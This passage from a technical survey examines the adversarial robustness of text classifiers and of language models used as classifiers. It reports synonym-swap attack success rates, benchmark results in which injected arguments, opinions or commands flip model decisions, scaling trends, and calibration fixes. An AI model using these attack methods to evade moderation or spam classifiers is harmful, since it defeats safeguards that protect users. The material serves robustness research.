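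Some of the loss in accuracy on unaltered texts comes from treating similar words alike. Words with several senses link largely unrelated synonym groups, so pulling all synonyms together can merge words the classifier needs to tell apart. Accuracy on unaltered texts was lowest when Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the push away from other words.

The prototype networks lost almost no accuracy on long texts. BERT's accuracy changed from 92.6% to 92.9% on AG News and from 95.6% to 95.3% on IMDB. On short film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.8% while ELECTRA's rose from 87.6% to 98.5%, so there is no consistent pattern.

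Whether lower accuracy on unaltered texts is worth accepting depends on how many texts an attacker alters. For the LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, the triplet loss lowers accuracy by 3.3 points on unaltered questions and raises it by 55.6 points on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy once more than about 6% of the questions are attacks. Interval bounds lower accuracy by 20.4 points on unaltered questions and raise it by 35.1 points on attacked ones, so they help only above about 37%. A spam filter may well face that many attacks, but a program that sorts ordinary questions by topic probably does not.

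## Large language models used as classifiers

Most of the classifiers discussed so far had a classification head trained for the task. Many people now classify texts by asking a large language model questions such as "Is this review positive or negative?", sometimes after showing it a few labelled examples. The model answers with a word, and although nobody trains a head for the task, a hyperplane still determines which word it gives.

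### The hyperplane between two label words

A language model turns the prompt into feature vectors and uses the last one, $h$, to choose the next token. Its output layer holds a weight vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the score of a token is $u_t \cdot h$. To classify a review, one compares the scores of "positive" and "negative". They tie when

$$(u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}})\cdot h = 0,$$

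which is a hyperplane in feature space. As with BERT, the distance from $h$ to this hyperplane is the score gap divided by the length of the weight difference. If the model writes out some reasoning first, $h$ also depends on that reasoning, but the final comparison works the same way.

The model learned the two weight vectors by predicting words in all kinds of text, so its training did not aim to place this hyperplane midway between positive and negative reviews. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) examines the feature vectors of 2,048 prompts about restaurant reviews in OPT-2.7B, an older language model. The hyperplane between the label words separated the two classes badly because it had the wrong orientation.

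Suppose positive reviews centre on (3, 2), negative ones on (1, −2), and the weight difference is (1, 0). The score gaps at the two centres are 3 and 1, so the model classifies both kinds of review as positive. A common fix is to subtract a constant from the gap, which shifts the hyperplane without changing its direction. Subtracting 2 puts the centres on opposite sides of the hyperplane, each at distance 1 from it. The perpendicular bisector of the line between the centres would be at distance 2.24 from each.

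Hidden Calibration, the method in that paper, uses the bisector. It averages the feature vectors of 16 labelled examples per class and gives each new text the label of the nearest average. Across six models and ten datasets, it classified about 20% better than the strongest rival method. The encoder stayed the same, so the gain came from the position of the hyperplane. The experiments measured only ordinary performance. Testing whether the better hyperplane is also harder to cross would require running the same word swaps against both.

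### Synonym swaps against six models

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests the same label-only attack on both small classifiers and language models. In the strictest setting, the attack may query the model only 50 times for each one-sentence film review and 200 times for each Yelp review. Like earlier label-only attacks, it begins with random synonym swaps that change the label. It then repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym. A random draw determines whether it queries the model with the new text. The draw favours fluent texts close to the original, and positions where earlier swaps changed the label.

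The table gives the attack success rate and the average share of words changed, both in per cent, in the strictest setting.

| Model | Film reviews, success | Film reviews, words changed | Yelp, success | Yelp, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 95.1 | 13.3 | 96.8 | 6.8 |
| LSTM | 94.4 | 12.0 | 97.8 | 5.8 |
| BERT | 90.7 | 14.0 | 97.1 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion weights) | about 90 | 14.9 | 63.1 | 12.9 |
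| Vicuna (7 billion weights) | over 90 | 11.4 | 74.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o (a "mini" version) | 71.7 | 19.8 | 50.7 | 22.3 |

The language models, all since superseded, were harder to fool on long reviews. The attack had to change about 34 of 152 words in a Yelp review to fool GPT-4o, compared with 12 for BERT. The success rate depends only on how often the attack's first step, random synonym swaps, flips the label within the allowed number of queries, because the search that follows starts from a text that already has the wrong label. Allowing more queries might raise the rate.

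Many of the altered film reviews were not adversarial examples. Ten volunteers gave the original label to only 70.4% of a sample of reviews altered to fool BERT. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it gave the original label to 66.2% of such reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. On Yelp, it gave the original label to 94.7% of the altered reviews and 98.4% of the unaltered ones, so edits made to fool BERT hardly ever fooled GPT-4o there. Guo and colleagues did not have anyone judge the texts that fooled the language models. On Yelp, these texts contained more edits than those that fooled BERT, and in one of them a restaurant's "top notch" service became "top buttocks".

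### Arguments work better than synonyms

Typed decision models are a new kind of language model. They take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and return a probability for each answer instead of writing a reply. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the best-known one, TypeSafe's Jev, using 862 questions on subjects such as customer support and content moderation. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and let each attack adapt to Jev's outputs. Language models then reviewed the altered texts and discarded those whose correct answer had changed. When the researchers sent unchanged questions again, Jev got 0.17% wrong.

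They also gave the texts made against Jev to eight open models, without any further search. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions that each kind of change flipped.

| Change to the text | Jev | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 9.1 | 3.2–10.4 |
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 8.0 | 5.3–13.6 |
| Character edits | 24.1 | 6.7–12.7 |
| Irrelevant background added | 67.4 | 47.5–87.1 |
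| Someone's opinion about the answer added | 57.5 | 53.8–90.8 |
| Flawed argument added | 77.2 | 55.0–96.0 |
| Command to give a certain answer added | 92.0 | 52.8–89.7 |

In one example, the researchers asked Jev what a complete answer to "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" must provide. Jev chose "limit" with a confidence of 1.00, and still chose it after synonym swaps and a paraphrase. The researchers then added an argument that the number of cards depends on the customer's balance, so the answer must be the balance. Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

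Synonym swaps flipped 27.5% of the decisions before the review and 9.1% after it had discarded some of the texts. The strict stage of the review examined only texts that had fooled a model, so any valid texts it wrongly discarded lowered the success rates. The 9.1% figure also doesn't show that Jev is harder to fool than BERT, since TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell to between 5% and 15% when researchers allowed only swaps that preserved the meaning.

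The hyperplane-margin explanation does not cover the added arguments, because they are 30 to 180 words long, which is not a small edit. If a model goes from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in another, the original text was not close to a hyperplane. These models treat a text's assertions as evidence, so an attacker who can add sentences rarely needs the text to be near a boundary.

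The hyperplane-margin explanation does fit one result. Two of the open models choose the option whose vector is most similar to the text's, so the options act like class centres. Adding a wrong option that differs from the correct one in a single detail flipped 83.9% and 60.6% of their correct decisions, compared with 8.3% for Jev. The added option acts as a new centre next to the correct one, so the hyperplane between them is close to every text that belongs to the correct option. The test is small, with at most 67 altered questions, and both models answered only about half of the original questions correctly.

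### Larger models are not reliably more robust

If high dimension made classifiers fragile, larger models should be easier to attack, because their feature vectors have more dimensions. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using six classification tasks and models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. They replaced each model's output layer with a classification head and trained the whole model on 20,000 examples, so these models had fitted hyperplanes. One attack used gradients to search for ten tokens to append to the text.

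On IMDB reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in the Pythia family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion weights raised the attack's success rate, and on a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. In a second family, Qwen2.5, larger models were more robust on IMDB but not on spam. When the researchers trained the models on attacked texts, larger models needed fewer texts to reach the same robustness, although each text took more computation.

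Two studies of related tasks also found no consistent trend with model size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, that score the quality of answers. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences worked better the larger the model was. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), BAE's word swaps often hurt larger models at least as much as smaller ones from the same family on multiple-choice questions, while character edits had little effect.

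### Harmless changes that push scores one way

The calculation for random noise assumed that noise pushes a feature vector towards the hyperplane as often as away from it. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that this assumption often fails in language models. They randomly changed prompts in ways a reader would ignore, either altering the format, such as turning "Sentence 1:" into "Sentence [I]-", or adding typing errors, invisible characters or markup to the text.

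Let a feature $M(x)$ be a number that the model computes for a prompt $x$, such as the score of a label, and let $\delta$ be a random change to the prompt. The shift is the average of $M(x+\delta)-M(x)$ over many such changes. If the shift were zero, the feature's values for the altered prompts would scatter around its value for the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was far from zero for many features.

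Changes to a unit's input can shift its average output even if the changes average to zero. A ReLU unit whose input is 0 outputs 0. If noise raises or lowers the input by 1 with equal probability, the unit outputs 1 or 0, so its average output is 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues prove a bound in which the shift appears as a separate term. Suppose that each of the $n$ entries of the input changes independently by at most $c$, and that $M$ has Lipschitz constant $\gamma$. Then, for $m$ prompts, the probability is at least $1-\varphi$ that no score changes by more than

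$$\varepsilon = C + c\,\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln\frac{2m}{\varphi}}.$$

$C$ is the largest average shift, in absolute value, among the $m$ prompts. The second term allows for variation around the average and comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions of independent variables. Changing one entry moves $M$ by at most $2c\gamma$, so the probability that $M$ differs from its average by more than $\xi$ is at most $2e^{-\xi^2/(2nc^2\gamma^2)}$. Multiplying this bound by $m$, setting the result equal to $\varphi$ and solving for $\xi$ gives the second term.

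This bound is a weaker guarantee than a much simpler one. A change of at most $c$ in each of $n$ entries has a Euclidean length of at most $c\sqrt{n}$, so a score with Lipschitz constant $\gamma$ can never change by more than $c\gamma\sqrt{n}$. The first bound's second term alone is at least 1.18 times as large. The shift $C$ is also at most $c\gamma\sqrt{n}$, so lowering the Lipschitz constant far enough would remove the shift too, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that it would not. Their second bound, $\varepsilon = C + \sqrt{Vm/\varphi}$, is more useful because it replaces the Lipschitz constant with $V$, the largest variance of the change in score. For a single prompt with a shift of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this bound guarantees that the change in score is below 2.9 in at least 95% of cases.

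### Subtracting the shift

If the shift is systematic, one can measure and subtract it. Zhou and colleagues tried this on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, using nine classification tasks. They kept only task-model pairs with accuracy of at least 70% on the original prompts and a drop of more than one point on the altered ones. For each pair, they used 200 examples with 200 random changes each.

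The first correction subtracts a constant from each label's score, which moves the hyperplane parallel to itself. For 16 of 23 combinations of task, model and kind of change, the researchers found no constant that clearly improved both accuracy on the altered prompts and the bound. When Llama had to choose the option that made a short story consistent, format changes lowered its accuracy by 20.9 points. Subtracting a constant recovered 11.1 points but lowered accuracy on the original prompts by 10.1.

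The second correction predicts the shift with a linear function of the feature vector, fitted on pairs of original and altered prompts without their labels. Since the function is linear, one can merge it into the output layer, which rotates the hyperplane as well as moving it and leaves the encoder unchanged. The table gives averages over tasks, in percent. Losses and changes on original prompts are relative to the model's accuracy on the original prompts.

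| Change | Model | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss recovered | Effect on original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Format | Olmo-3-7B | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Format | Qwen-3-8B | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Text | Olmo-3-7B | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Text | Qwen-3-8B | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

Llama's low average recovery for format changes comes from one task, sorting stereotypes into four kinds, where the changes did little harm and the correction did more harm than they did. Without that task, the average is 58%. On a question-answering task with text changes, the correction recovered 2.3 of the 23.2 points Llama had lost but lowered its score on the original prompts by 36.3 points. On the story task with format changes, the correction lowered Olmo's accuracy on both the original and the changed prompts.

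Adding a constant to the score gaps can undo a shift that is the same for both classes, but not one that differs between them. Suppose two prompts from opposite classes have score gaps of 2 and −2. If the changes lower both gaps by 1.5, to 0.5 and −3.5, adding 1.5 restores them. If the changes instead move the gaps towards each other, to 0.5 and −0.5, any constant that moves one gap back towards its original value moves the other further away. The changes can also push the gaps apart, which makes the model more accurate. This seems to have happened when Llama detected threats in online comments. Format changes raised its accuracy by 4.7 points, and the correction lowered it by 6.1.

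Where the correction works, the altered prompts were still separable in feature space, but the hyperplane was in the wrong place for them. The losses on original prompts suggest that no single hyperplane suits both kinds equally well.

Sutton and colleagues, including Zhou and Tyukin, had found image classifiers fairly insensitive to random noise. In the later paper, Zhou, Tyukin and their colleagues attribute the difference to the feature vectors of one task varying in only about four or five directions. In five dimensions, the part of a random push along the normal is typically 45% of the push's length, compared with about 3.6% in BERT's 768 dimensions.

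### Distance is only half of the comparison

A large distance from the hyperplane protects a text against small disturbances. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small classifiers and ran each one under different settings, such as number formats that round more coarsely. The total variation between two runs is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The winning class can lose at most this much probability and a rival can gain at most this much, so a label can flip only if the winner's lead was at most twice the total variation. Accordingly, rounding changed labels only where two classes were nearly tied.

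Padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, changed the position number of every real word in classifiers built on GPT-2, so the network received a different input for the same text. The label changed in about one comparison in five, including cases where the classifier had been confident. Pretrained models that encode only the distances between words did not have this problem.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, measured distance and shift together, in language models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They added an unrelated passage of text to each question and compared the score gap between "yes" and "no" without the passage, $m_0$, with the gap after adding it, $m_c$. The two were related by approximately

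$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b.$$

For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about whether an object is in the picture, the line had slope $a$ = 0.55 and intercept $b$ = −1.05, and it explained 90% of the variation. On this line, a gap of 3 becomes 0.6, so the answer stays "yes", while a gap of 1 becomes −0.5 and the answer flips. A "yes" flips when its gap is below 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9. Since the weight vectors of "yes" and "no" are the same for every question, the gap is proportional to the distance from the hyperplane, and answers close to it did flip most often. But a "no" with a gap of −1 moves to −1.6, farther from the hyperplane. Whether an answer flips can therefore depend on its side of the hyperplane as well as its distance.

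An edit therefore changes a text's label only if it moves the text towards the hyperplane by more than the text's distance from it. Zhou and colleagues use this comparison to certify individual prompts. A prompt passes if its distance exceeds the average shift towards the hyperplane plus an allowance for variation in the shift. The models classified altered versions of the passing prompts almost perfectly, but did much worse on those of the others. For Qwen with format changes, 9.4% of the prompts passed before the correction and 55.7% after it.
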